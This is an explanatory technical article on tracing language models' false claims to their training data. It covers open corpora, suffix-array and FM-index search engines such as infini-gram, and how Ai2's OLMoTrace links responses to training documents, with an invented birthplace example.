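# Tracing a language model's false claims to documents in its training data

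## False claims, open training data and the three possible origins of an error

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. It produces false sentences as fluently as true ones. A *false claim* is a statement by a model that conflicts with established fact, which researchers usually call a hallucination. The claim may have appeared in a document that the developers used for training, or the model may have put it together itself. Some developers publish their training text, so anyone can search it for the false claim and for the correct fact.

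"Hallucination" often covers more than false claims. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to generated facts that conflict with established knowledge and also to facts that a text supplied with the prompt does not support. Under the second definition, a summary of a news article may contain a hallucination that is true but missing from the article. Judging a claim against established knowledge also requires choosing a reference work, and because reference works disagree, some claims judged false using one would be judged true using another.

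### How training turns text into weights

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers assemble a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and have the model predict each token from the tokens before it. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public English corpus of the same name contains 2.3 trillion words and 3.1 trillion tokens, or roughly four tokens for every three words. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The algorithm does this whether or not the text is true, so the model is trained to predict a sentence that gives the wrong birthplace in the same way as one that gives the right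 birthplace.

Post-training comes after pretraining and uses far less text. It trains the model on example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that a program can score, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers now often add a stage between the two, called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen selection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion more that include very long documents, all before post-training. An error can enter at any stage, though pretraining supplies nearly all the text.

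None of these stages records which documents changed which weights, and the adjustments from trillions of tokens accumulate in the same weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 170 for each weight, so it has no room to store a copy of the corpus, let alone an index to it. If a user asks the bare model where it got a fact, the reference it gives is also a prediction and can be wrong in the same way as the fact. Tracing therefore has to be done from outside the model, by comparing its output with the training text.

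### Two questions about one birthplace

In an invented example, a user asks a model about the cartographer Edda Varnholt, and the model answers that she was born in Bergen, when she was actually born in Trondheim. The corpus may or may not contain a document that gives her birthplace as Bergen, and may or may not contain one that gives it as Trondheim, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Some document gives Trondheim (true) | No document gives Trondheim |
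|---|---|---|
| **Some document gives Bergen (false)** | Repetition and misrecall together | Repetition |
| **No document gives Bergen** | Misrecall | Fabrication |

A false claim is a *repetition* if the corpus contains the same false claim, or the same words in a context where they meant something else. It is a *misrecall* if the corpus contains the correct fact, and a *fabrication* if the corpus contains none of these. The scheme comes from Ravichander and colleagues, who label misrecall Type A, repetition Type B and fabrication Type C.

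An error can be both repetition and misrecall, though the letters A and B can make the two look mutually exclusive. A corpus of billions of web pages may well contain both a mistake about a person and the correct fact, at least for people who attract many pages. Any study that gives each error a single label needs a rule for these cases, which fall in the top left cell. A rule that favors repetition attributes these errors to the corpus, while one that favors misrecall attributes the same errors to the model.

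The clause about context matters because a document can contain a false claim while correcting it. For example, a local history site might say, "Many books have Varnholt born in Bergen, but the parish register gives Trondheim." That one document would put the error in the top left cell, although nobody who read it would come away believing that Varnholt was born in Bergen.

The category names also sound like causes, and the two questions do not reach that far. Three things need to stay apart:

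- whether the words are in the corpus: "born in Bergen" certainly occurs in any large one, about thousands of other people;
- whether the false claim is in the corpus, which takes a document that says it of Varnholt;
- whether that document caused the model to give the answer.

The corpus could contain a page with the false claim that had no effect on the model's answer. Bergen is a common birthplace in Norwegian biographies, and the model might have given it for any Norwegian cartographer whose details it had failed to learn. A model retrained without the page might still answer Bergen. The evidence for fabrication is a search that finds no source, but a search for "born in Bergen" will miss a page that mentions "her native Bergen" or makes the claim in Norwegian.

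### What the answer changes

If the error repeats a false claim on a page, correcting or deleting that page before the next training run might fix it, though the page may not have been the cause. This remedy doesn't help with a pure misrecall, because the documents are already right. The problem is instead how well the model learned the fact in training or how well the question prompts the model to recall it. More frequent mentions of the fact in the training data might help, as might a search tool that lets the model look up the birthplace.

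When a model fabricates a claim because a fact is missing from its training data, developers can add the fact once they know it is missing, but no corpus will ever contain the birthplace of everyone a user might ask about. The general remedy is a model that abstains by saying it does not know. Abstaining would also help with misrecalls that better training cannot fix. Knowing what share of errors comes from each origin helps developers choose a remedy. If most are misrecalls, for example, cleaning the training documents would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

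### Open corpora and the models trained on them

An open corpus is a pretraining corpus that anyone can download or search. The table lists the ones most relevant to tracing studies. Their token counts are only roughly comparable because tokenizers split text differently.

| Corpus | Year | Size | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2019 | about 8 million web pages, 38 gigabytes | small research models |
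| C4 | 2020 | 175 billion tokens | T5 |
| The Pile | 2020 | 387 billion tokens | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| RedPajama v1 | 2023 | 1.2 trillion tokens | INCITE |
| RedPajama v2 | 2023 | 30 trillion tokens, lightly filtered | left to each developer to filter further |
| Dolma | 2024 | 3.1 trillion tokens | first OLMo |
| olmo-mix-1124 | 2024 | 4.6 trillion tokens | OLMo 2 |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 2025 | about 6 trillion tokens | Olmo 3 |

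C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) consists of filtered web pages. The Pile adds books, papers and code, and EleutherAI, the research group that compiled it, trained the Pythia models on it. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the sixteen Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order, and EleutherAI saved copies of each during training. A researcher can therefore work out which data a given copy had been trained on. The OLMo corpora come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. *OLMo* (2024) presents the first models and the Dolma corpus, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds a separate mid-training corpus, dolmino-mix-1124, to the main mix.

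Dolma's contents give some idea of where a false birthplace might come from. Of its 3.1 trillion tokens, 81 percent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which anyone can write on any subject. Code, Reddit posts and scientific papers make up most of the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 4.3 billion tokens, about one in seven hundred.

A live web search is a poor substitute for searching such a corpus. Soldaini and colleagues started with 175 terabytes of Common Crawl text, and their first cleaning pass reduced it to 28 terabytes by dropping non-English pages and much-repeated paragraphs. Later filters removed low-quality text and individual sentences that a classifier marked as toxic. The filters may have removed a false page that a search engine finds today, or the page may have gone up after the last crawl.

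Most "open" models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights but not the training data. A fully open model, as Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement uses the term, has public training data, code and weights. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 selected releases up to August 2026. All 14 that it classes as open source disclosed enough for others to reproduce the data, and none of the 27 open-weight releases did. The 14 include Pythia, the three OLMo generations, Apertus from Switzerland, Marin from Stanford, and K2-V2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found the data recipe in none.

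New fully open models keep arriving. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from September, accompanies a model with 16 billion weights and includes its data mixtures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) followed in October. On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the newest, a suite of five small models from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with training data and 1,707 intermediate copies. Ai2 intends the suite as a successor to Pythia. It is appealing for tracing because pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one eight-processor machine, so a researcher could plausibly change the data and train again.

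### Matched and proxy corpora

A matched corpus is the text a model was trained on. A proxy corpus is public text that stands in for training data the developer has not released. The same corpus can be either, depending on the model. RedPajama v1 is a matched corpus for the INCITE models but a proxy for the training data of Meta's first LLaMA. Meta described that data's sources without releasing the data, and RedPajama's makers rebuilt the collection from the description. OpenWebText likewise imitates WebText, the unreleased collection of web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

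A proxy corpus provides weaker evidence whether or not it contains the claim. If it contains the page that puts Varnholt's birth in Bergen, the model may still not have been trained on that page. If it has no page giving either Bergen or Trondheim as the birthplace, the model's real corpus may contain both claims, so their absence from the proxy doesn't show that the model fabricated its answer. Proxies work better for widespread errors, because a mistake on ten thousand pages is probably in every large web corpus. Claims about an obscure cartographer like Varnholt are close to the worst case.

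A matched corpus should contain all the data the model was trained on and nothing else. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released both the 6-trillion-token pretraining mix and the 9-trillion-token pool it drew the mix from, and a hit in the pool proves little if the document was left out of the mix. Apertus 1.5 continues from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so its matched corpus must also include the older model's data. The corpus should include data from later training stages too. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches responses against all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo 2 model's training data, including the 1.6 billion from post-training.

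The developers of the leading commercial models do not disclose their training corpora. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on whether they reveal the size and composition of their data and give outsiders access to it or the means to rebuild it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and four others scored zero. Only IBM got full marks, which suggests that a company can do all of this if it wants to, but copyright suits give the others a reason not to.

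The European Union and, since January 2026, California require developers to describe their training data, but only in outline. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI has also published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under the European rules. Nobody can look up a birthplace in such a summary, and an outsider cannot fill in any of the four cells for GPT-6 Astra without a proxy.

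Firm evidence about the origins of false claims therefore comes from fully open models, which *Apertus 1.5* reports still trail open-weight ones in capability. The gap may be small on plain factual recall. Ettinger and colleagues report that their Olmo 3.1 Think model, with 32 billion weights, scored 30.9 percent on PopQA, a set of short factual questions on topics such as birthplaces. The open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size scored 30.7 percent, and Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3 scored 30.2. The open models are therefore reasonable stand-ins for others of their size, and they get about two-thirds of the answers wrong, which leaves many errors to trace. It is harder to know whether the much larger commercial models go wrong in the same proportions.

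## How a corpus of trillions of tokens is made searchable

Tracing Varnholt's false birthplace to its source starts with finding a few words among trillions. The simplest way is to read the whole corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, tested a search engine on disks that deliver 1.2 gigabytes a second. At that speed, one pass over DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 16.7 terabytes, takes almost four hours. A program can look for many phrases in one pass, but each follow-up search takes another four hours.

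Infini-gram, a search engine built by Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), sorts the text once and stores the resulting order in a suffix array, instead of counting every phrase in advance. In *Infini-gram*, they estimate that a table of all the five-token phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and it could not be used to look up six-token phrases.

### A suffix array for ten words

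Here is a corpus of ten words, two short statements run together without capitals or punctuation:

*varnholt was born in trondheim lunde was born in bergen*

A suffix is the text from a given word to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has ten suffixes. The table lists them in alphabetical order. Its last column matters only for infini-gram mini, which is discussed further down.

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix | Word before it |
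|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | bergen | in |
| 2 | 8 | born in bergen | was |
| 3 | 3 | born in trondheim lunde was … | was |
| 4 | 9 | in bergen | born |
| 5 | 4 | in trondheim lunde was … | born |
| 6 | 6 | lunde was born in bergen | trondheim |
| 7 | 5 | trondheim lunde was born … | in |
| 8 | 1 | varnholt was born in trondheim … | (start) |
| 9 | 7 | was born in bergen | lunde |
| 10 | 2 | was born in trondheim lunde … | varnholt |

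The suffix array is the list of starting positions: 10, 8, 3, 9, 4, 6, 5, 1, 7, 2. It doesn't need to include the suffixes, because a program can start reading the corpus at any position.

To find "born in", the program starts in the middle, at row 5. That row, "in trondheim", comes after "born in" alphabetically, so any match must be in rows 1 to 4. The program then checks row 2, which matches, and row 1, "bergen", which comes before "born in", so the matches begin at row 2. A second search, for the last match, finds that row 3 matches and row 4 does not. The matches are rows 2 and 3, so "born in" occurs twice.

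Each occurrence of a phrase begins exactly one suffix, and each suffix has exactly one row, so the number of rows that begin with the phrase equals the number of times it occurs. Alphabetical order puts these rows next to each other, so the program can count them by subtracting one row number from another, without visiting each occurrence. Counting a phrase that occurs a million times therefore takes about as long as counting one that occurs twice.

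The matching rows also give the locations. Row 2 points to word 8 and row 3 to word 3, and the surrounding words show that the first passage is about Lunde and the second about Varnholt. A search for "born in bergen" finds only row 2, which is about Lunde, so this corpus contains the phrase but not the false claim about Varnholt.

A search for the full sentence "varnholt was born in bergen" ends between rows 7 and 8 with a count of zero. Row 8 shares the first four words with the query, and no row shares more. OLMoTrace, Ai2's tool for tracing responses, uses the rows next to where a search ends to find the longest matching runs in a response.

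Each step of a binary search halves the number of rows left to consider. Ten rows take at most four steps, because 1 doubled four times is 16. If 1 is doubled 42 times, the result is about 4.4 trillion, so a corpus of 4 trillion tokens takes at most 42 steps to find each end of the stretch, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

### Infini-gram: fast, exact and large

Liu and colleagues built infini-gram to revive an old kind of language model, which predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the same words in a corpus. Tracing studies use infini-gram's counting engine, which stores each token as a two-byte number and each position in the suffix array as five bytes, for a total of seven bytes per token.

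For 4 trillion tokens, the index comes to 28 terabytes. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, give the same figure for the OLMo 2 pretraining corpus. They report that the index has to be built only once, which takes about 100 hours on 128 CPUs, and that searching it takes about 300 megabytes of memory and no graphics processors. A search needs so little memory because the index stays on disk and the program reads only a few places in it.

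Building the index takes far more memory, since the sorting program jumps around the text and so has to hold it in memory. For RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues used a machine with 128 CPUs and a tebibyte of memory for about two days. When a corpus is too large to fit in memory, they split it into parts called shards, index each one, and add up the counts. Separate corpora can be combined in the same way if they use the same tokenizer and do not overlap. A researcher with one index for pretraining data and another for mid-training data can therefore search both without building a third.

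Disk reads limit the speed of a search. Liu and colleagues estimate that a search in OLMoTrace, which runs on infini-gram, takes about 40 steps in each of 12 shards, with two disk reads per step (one in the array and one in the text). That makes about 960 reads, which their disks can deliver in 12 milliseconds. This is consistent with the original infini-gram paper, where counting a phrase in RedPajama took about 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase had two tokens or a thousand.

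Researchers can query infini-gram through a free online service, without needing 28 terabytes of their own storage. The service's documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists indexes for C4, the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and the full training data of several OLMo 2 models.

Because infini-gram searches tokens, a match has to begin and end at token boundaries. A search for "a" counts the word "a", not the letter inside other words. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, built their own suffix array for RedPajama. Its tokenizer splits "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto". The same word can split into different tokens when it is written in capitals or has no space before it, so a search for only "Varnholt" could miss a page headed "VARNHOLT". Zhang and colleagues therefore search for each key phrase with several variants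 of capitalization and spacing.

### Infini-gram mini: a smaller index that takes longer to search

Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists use to search DNA sequences. *Koala* (2023) had already applied the same idea to pretraining corpora. An FM-index is based on the Burrows–Wheeler transform, shown in the last column of the table above, which lists the word before each suffix. Repeated words cluster in this column. For example, "was" and "born" each appear twice in a row. This makes the column easy to compress, and the full text can be rebuilt from it, so the index does not need a separate copy of the corpus.

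The program uses this column to search for a phrase from its last word to its first. To find "born in", it starts with "in", which begins the suffixes in rows 4 and 5. The last column has "born" in both rows, so "born in" occurs twice. To find "was born in", the program next needs the rows that begin with "born in". Copies of a word appear in the last column in the same order as the rows that begin with that word, because both orders depend on the text that follows it. The first and second "born" in the column therefore correspond to the first and second rows that begin with "born", which are rows 2 and 3. The last column has "was" in both, so "was born in" also occurs twice.

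The real index does this with bytes, which in English text are single characters. It stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. To find the position of a match whose entry isn't stored, the program steps back through the text until it reaches a stored entry.

Xu and colleagues report an index 0.44 times the size of the corpus. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three 2025 Common Crawl releases, in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual CPUs. The indexes take up 20 terabytes. The index for DCLM-baseline alone is 7.5 terabytes, about a quarter of the roughly 30 terabytes that infini-gram needs at seven bytes for each of the corpus's 4.3 trillion tokens. The paper also reports a size of 7 percent relative to a standard suffix array, but that array has an entry for every byte.

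Infini-gram mini is slower than infini-gram. It took up to 0.4 seconds to count a query of up to ten characters, and 25 seconds to count one of a thousand characters on DCLM-baseline. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) timed both engines on FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram finished 95 percent of its searches within 11 milliseconds, while infini-gram mini needed 152 milliseconds on only a fifth of the corpus. Either is fast enough for a study of a few thousand claims. Infini-gram mini also has the advantage of ignoring token boundaries, so a search for "Varnhol" finds both "Varnholt" and "Varnholm".

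### Inverted indexes: WIMBD and ROOTS

An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. If the two statements in the ten-word corpus were separate documents, the entry for "born" would list both, the entry for "varnholt" would list only the first, and the entry for "bergen" only the second. A search for documents with both "varnholt" and "bergen" would compare those two lists and find no document in common.

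*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) uses this design in a toolkit called WIMBD. The toolkit relies on Elasticsearch, search software that can look up a word, a sequence of words or a combination using AND and OR. The paper examines ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. According to Xu and colleagues, the index is about twice the size of the text.

WIMBD also shows why a count of matching documents can mislead. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents and more than 60 percent of the Pile's were duplicates. The Pile's share is partly due to its compilers repeating some sources on purpose. A thousand pages that give Bergen as Varnholt's birthplace may all be copies of one page. The count measures the model's exposure to the claim, since the model trained on each copy, but not how many people made the mistake independently.

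An index may also cover only part of the training data. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes an Elasticsearch index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the model Apertus. If a search finds nothing, the claim could still be in the other 43 percent.

The ROOTS search tool combines two designs. ROOTS is the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train BLOOM, a model covering 46 human languages that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) built a suffix array for exact searches, which are sensitive even to capitals and punctuation. For looser searches, they split the documents into snippets of up to 128 words and ranked them with BM25, a standard formula that scores a snippet higher for containing more of the query's words in any order, especially the rare ones.

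Several of their searches bear directly on false claims:

- At least five snippets in the corpus wrongly argue that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.
- Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, BLOOM wrote that it had first gone from San Francisco to Cairo in the late 19th century. The researchers found no such claim in the corpus, and no mention of anything else making that journey.
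- The corpus has 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, all to Elizabeth I in 1603. A researcher who only counted matches could conclude that BLOOM had read about the death of Elizabeth II in 2022.

### Searching for two names at once

An exact search for a sentence misses documents that word the same claim differently, so researchers often search for two names instead. Searching for both names anywhere in a document can return unrelated mentions, because some documents are enormous. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in both the Pile and RedPajama is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, which must contain a huge number of unrelated pairs of names. Requiring the two names to appear close together, within a set window of text, avoids this problem.

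Min and colleagues use infini-gram to count how often two names occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. They leave out the words that relate the names, because "employed by" and "worked at" can express the same fact, while names vary less. In one of their cases, a model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as a film's director but gave his mother as Anna Żuławski instead of Małgorzata Braunek. The names Xawery Żuławski and Anna Żuławski never occur together in the OLMo 2 corpus.

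Min and colleagues point out that a count of zero is stronger evidence than a positive count. Two names can occur together for many reasons, so a positive count is weak evidence that the corpus contains the claim. A count of zero suggests that no page contains the claim, at least under those names, though the search could miss pages that have "Zulawski" without the Polish letters.

Some zeros are also artifacts of the search. By default, infini-gram's online service allows at most 100 tokens between two terms, though users can raise the limit to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the service by default examines a random sample of 50,000 documents. According to the documentation, even a search for "birds AND oil" can return zero because of this sampling. "Bergen" surely has more than 50,000 matches in a web corpus. For a rare name like Varnholt, it is safer to retrieve and read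 every page that mentions her.

### Search that tolerates changed wording

SoftMatcha 2 extends suffix array search to phrases that differ slightly from the query. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar ways, and accepts phrases whose words have vectors close to those in the query. It also accepts phrases with words added or dropped. In FineWeb-Edu, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and the more usual "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. A SoftMatcha 2 search for the first phrase also finds the second, which an exact search would miss.

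Trying every combination of similar words would take too long, so the program builds the phrase one word at a time. After each word, it looks up the partial phrases and drops those that the corpus does not contain. Yoneda and colleagues report that with this and two related shortcuts, each added token multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 instead of 5.2. Over five tokens, the number grows by a factor of about 64 instead of about 3,700. They also arranged the index so that each exact lookup needs only one disk read. On the full 1.4 trillion tokens, 95 percent of the flexible searches finished within 0.28 seconds. The index takes 21.6 terabytes, including the text.

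They tested what flexibility adds by searching FineWeb-Edu for questions from seven benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions as present in the corpus. Flexible search flagged another 36, and a manual check confirmed 29 of them. In 11 of the 29, the corpus had the same question with different numbers. Such matches are useful for checking whether a model was trained on test questions, but they are a problem for someone tracing a false claim. "Olympics silver medalist" scores 85 percent similarity to the gold medalist query, almost as high as "olympic gold medalist" at 86. Flexible search treats Bergen and Trondheim as just as interchangeable, so a search for the false birthplace may well return the true one, and someone has to read the matches to tell them apart.

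The program also compares single words, so it does not recognize "U.S." and "United States" as the same. It looks for words in the same order as in the query, so it would probably miss "Bergen, Varnholt's native city".

Embedding search compares whole passages by using a neural network to turn each one into a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they share few words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for reworded benchmark problems in Olmo 3's training data. They processed all the post-training data but only 1 percent of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, which took two days on eight H100 graphics processors. At that rate, the full pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens would take roughly half a year on the same machine. A random 1 percent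 sample is enough to estimate how common something is, but it has only a 1 percent chance of including a page that occurs once.

Texts with similar vectors can differ in content, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model judge the closest matches. Only 60 to 85 percent of pairs with similarity scores above 0.8, where 1 is identical, were real duplicates. The model also missed 30 percent of one kind of duplicate in a set of programming problems, according to the researchers' hand labels.

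Their results suggest how much exact matching can miss. They ran the duplicate filters that several developers use on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single filter caught more than 6.5 percent. Most of these filters look for shared strings of text, and the duplicates were programming problems, which can be restated with almost no words in common. A reworded claim about Varnholt would normally keep her name, so a search for the name should find a much larger share. Still, when a search misses a paraphrase, a claim the model repeated from its training data can look like one it made up.

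### Text that is no longer there

An index cannot find text that developers removed before building it. This does no harm if the model was trained on the same text, but the searchable text sometimes differs from the training text. Piktus and colleagues note that a script removed personal details from part of ROOTS before BLOOM's training, while the dataset behind the search tool still contained them. They also found a news article that had lost its opening paragraphs during processing. If those paragraphs had contained a correct birthplace, the article's presence in the corpus would not mean that the model had been trained on that fact.

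Deduplication usually leaves one copy of a repeated text, so a search can still find the claim, but the number of matches does not measure how common the claim was on the web.

The table shows what each design would do if the corpus said in different ways that Varnholt was born in Bergen. For embedding search, it shows the case where someone has processed the whole corpus.

| What the corpus contains | Exact phrase (infini-gram, infini-gram mini, ROOTS exact search) | Words or names together (WIMBD, ROOTS loose search, window queries) | SoftMatcha 2 | Embedding search |
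|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same words | finds | finds | finds | usually finds |
| Paraphrase: "Bergen, Varnholt's native city" | misses | finds | probably misses | usually finds |
| Alias: a page that uses only her pen name | misses unless the user searches for the pen name | misses unless the user searches for the pen name | misses most | may find |
| Spelling: "Warnholt" | misses | misses unless the user adds the variant | finds common variants, but probably not of rare names | may find |
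| Another language: "Varnholt ble født i Bergen" | misses | finds if the names stay the same and the index covers the language | misses | finds if the network handles both languages |
| Page removed by filtering | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| Extra copies removed by deduplication | finds the remaining copy | finds the remaining copy | finds the remaining copy | usually finds the remaining copy |

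## How OLMoTrace links a response to training documents

OLMoTrace takes a whole response and automatically selects which phrases to look up, whereas a researcher using the exact-phrase engines has to choose them. Ai2 released it in April 2025 as a button in the Ai2 Playground, a website where anyone can chat with the institute's models. Clicking the button highlights some phrases in the response and shows, in a side panel, training documents that contain those phrases word for word. OLMoTrace starts searching only after the response is finished. GeekWire, a technology news site, contrasts this with Perplexity, an AI search service that finds documents first and uses them to write its answer.

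OLMoTrace finds the longest runs of text that a response shares with the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, retrieves documents containing each, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents.

### Finding the longest matches

The ten-word corpus from the last section can illustrate the first step if we treat its two statements as separate documents: "varnholt was born in trondheim" and "lunde was born in bergen". The model's response is the false sentence "varnholt was born in bergen". For each word of the response, OLMoTrace runs one search using the text from that word to the end.

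| Search text | Longest match in the corpus | Words covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| varnholt was born in bergen | varnholt was born in | 1 to 4 | kept |
| was born in bergen | was born in bergen | 2 to 5 | kept |
| born in bergen | born in bergen | 3 to 5 | dropped |
| in bergen | in bergen | 4 to 5 | dropped |
| bergen | bergen | 5 | dropped |

Liu and colleagues found that the first row can be filled in with one search. Searching for "varnholt", then "varnholt was", and so on until the count fell to zero would take five searches, but only the last is needed. As the previous section showed, that search ends between two entries of the suffix array, and the program only has to compare the sentence with those two. The better match, "varnholt was born in trondheim …", shares four words with the sentence. Alphabetical order puts texts with the same beginning side by side, so an entry with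 five words in common would have been closer. The longest match from this starting point is therefore four words.

Each starting point has only one longest match, since any shorter match from the same word would be part of it. To remove matches that lie inside others, the program goes through the list from left to right and keeps a match only if it ends later than all the matches before it. "Born in bergen" starts later than "was born in bergen" but ends at the same word, so the program drops it. It drops the last two rows for the same reason.

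The saving is much larger for a response of normal length. A text of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 different runs of consecutive tokens, and OLMoTrace needs only 458 searches to find the longest matches among them. The searches are independent, so the program can run them at the same time. To keep matches readable, it does not let them continue past a period or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

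### Choosing what to show

Almost every word in a response occurs somewhere in the trillions of training tokens, so the matches from the first step cover nearly all of the response. In the second step, OLMoTrace keeps only 0.05 × L matches, rounded up, for a response of L tokens, or about one for every twenty tokens. It keeps those with the lowest *span unigram probability*, which is the product of the frequencies of the match's tokens, each expressed as a fraction of the training data. Every additional token lowers the product, and rare tokens lower it most, so the matches it keeps tend to be long, unusual or both.

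If the example sentence were the whole response, OLMoTrace would keep only one of the two matches, because five percent of five tokens rounds up to one. Both matches contain "was born in", so the choice depends on how rare the remaining word is. In a real corpus, "Varnholt" would be far rarer than "Bergen", so the tool would highlight "varnholt was born in" and discard "was born in bergen", leaving the false word unhighlighted.

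For each match it keeps, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. An early version discarded any match with more than ten occurrences, which would have hidden the most widespread errors. Liu and colleagues dropped that rule because many documents have more than ten copies in the pretraining data. The current version shows these errors, but it returns ten documents whether a false claim appears on twelve pages or twelve thousand, so a user who wants to know how often the phrase occurs has to count it with infini-gram.

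The fourth step joins overlapping matches into one highlight and combines passages from the same document. This makes the page easier to read, but it can mislead. If the false sentence about Varnholt were part of a longer response, both matches might survive the second step. Because they overlap, the tool would highlight all of "varnholt was born in bergen", a sentence that neither document contains. A user would have to open the documents to see that one is about Lunde and the other gives Trondheim as Varnholt's birthplace.

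### Ranking the documents with BM25

A response of 458 tokens can have 23 surviving matches and up to 230 passages, so the order matters. OLMoTrace sorts them with BM25, the formula that the ROOTS search tool uses for its looser searches. BM25 scores a document by adding up a contribution from each word of the query. In its common form, the contribution of one word is

idf × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × d / a))

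where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, d is the document's length and a is the average length. The constants k and b are settings, often about 1.5 and 0.75. The first factor, idf (inverse document frequency), is larger for rarer words. If n of N documents contain the word, it is the natural logarithm of (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5).

If the tool has fetched 100 passages, of which 3 contain "Varnholt" and 40 contain "born", the idf is 3.33 for "Varnholt" and 0.40 for "born", so one mention of the name adds about eight times as much to a passage's score as one mention of "born". Each further mention of a word adds less than the one before, and in a passage of average length, ten mentions contribute only 2.2 times as much as one. A mention also contributes less in a longer passage, because a long text contains many words by chance. With these settings, a single mention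 in a passage of twice the average length contributes about 30 percent less than in one of average length.

OLMoTrace scores only the documents it has just fetched, using the user's prompt and the whole response as the query. It therefore measures a word's rarity among those documents alone. The tool sorts the scores into three levels of relevance, shown as stronger or weaker colors, and gives each highlight the color of its most relevant document.

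BM25 matches words without considering what a document states. The page that gives Trondheim as the birthplace would rank above the page about Lunde because "Varnholt" is the rarer name, so the user would happen to find the correct birthplace at the top of the panel. But an otherwise similar page that repeated the false claim would rank even higher, because it would also contain "Bergen".

### Scale, speed and coverage

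For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the largest model it covered at launch, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Of these tokens, 4.575 trillion come from pretraining, 34 billion from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training. Post-training data makes up only about one token in 2,900, but some of the errors Ai2 has traced come from it.

Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the Playground, using a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no graphics processor. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. Disk reads account for most of this time. One search needs about 960 reads, so the 458 searches for an average response need about 440,000. At the disks' maximum of 80,000 reads a second, these would take 5.5 seconds. The measured time is somewhat shorter, probably because some of the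 data was already in the computer's memory.

Ai2's April 2025 press release lists three models that work with OLMoTrace: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. Ai2 added Olmo 3 when it released that model in November 2025, and Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reports that the tool also works with Olmo 3.1. Ai2's November 30, 2026 overview of new releases presents the Olmicro models but doesn't mention OLMoTrace. The code is open source, so any developer with access to a model's full training data could use the tool with that model.

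### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues tested whether the panel shows useful documents by having a human expert rate the top five for each of the 98 conversations from 0 to 3. A document scored 0 if it was on a different topic, 1 if it was on a broader topic, 2 if it was on the right topic but in a slightly different context, and 3 if it directly matched the topic and scope. The first document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

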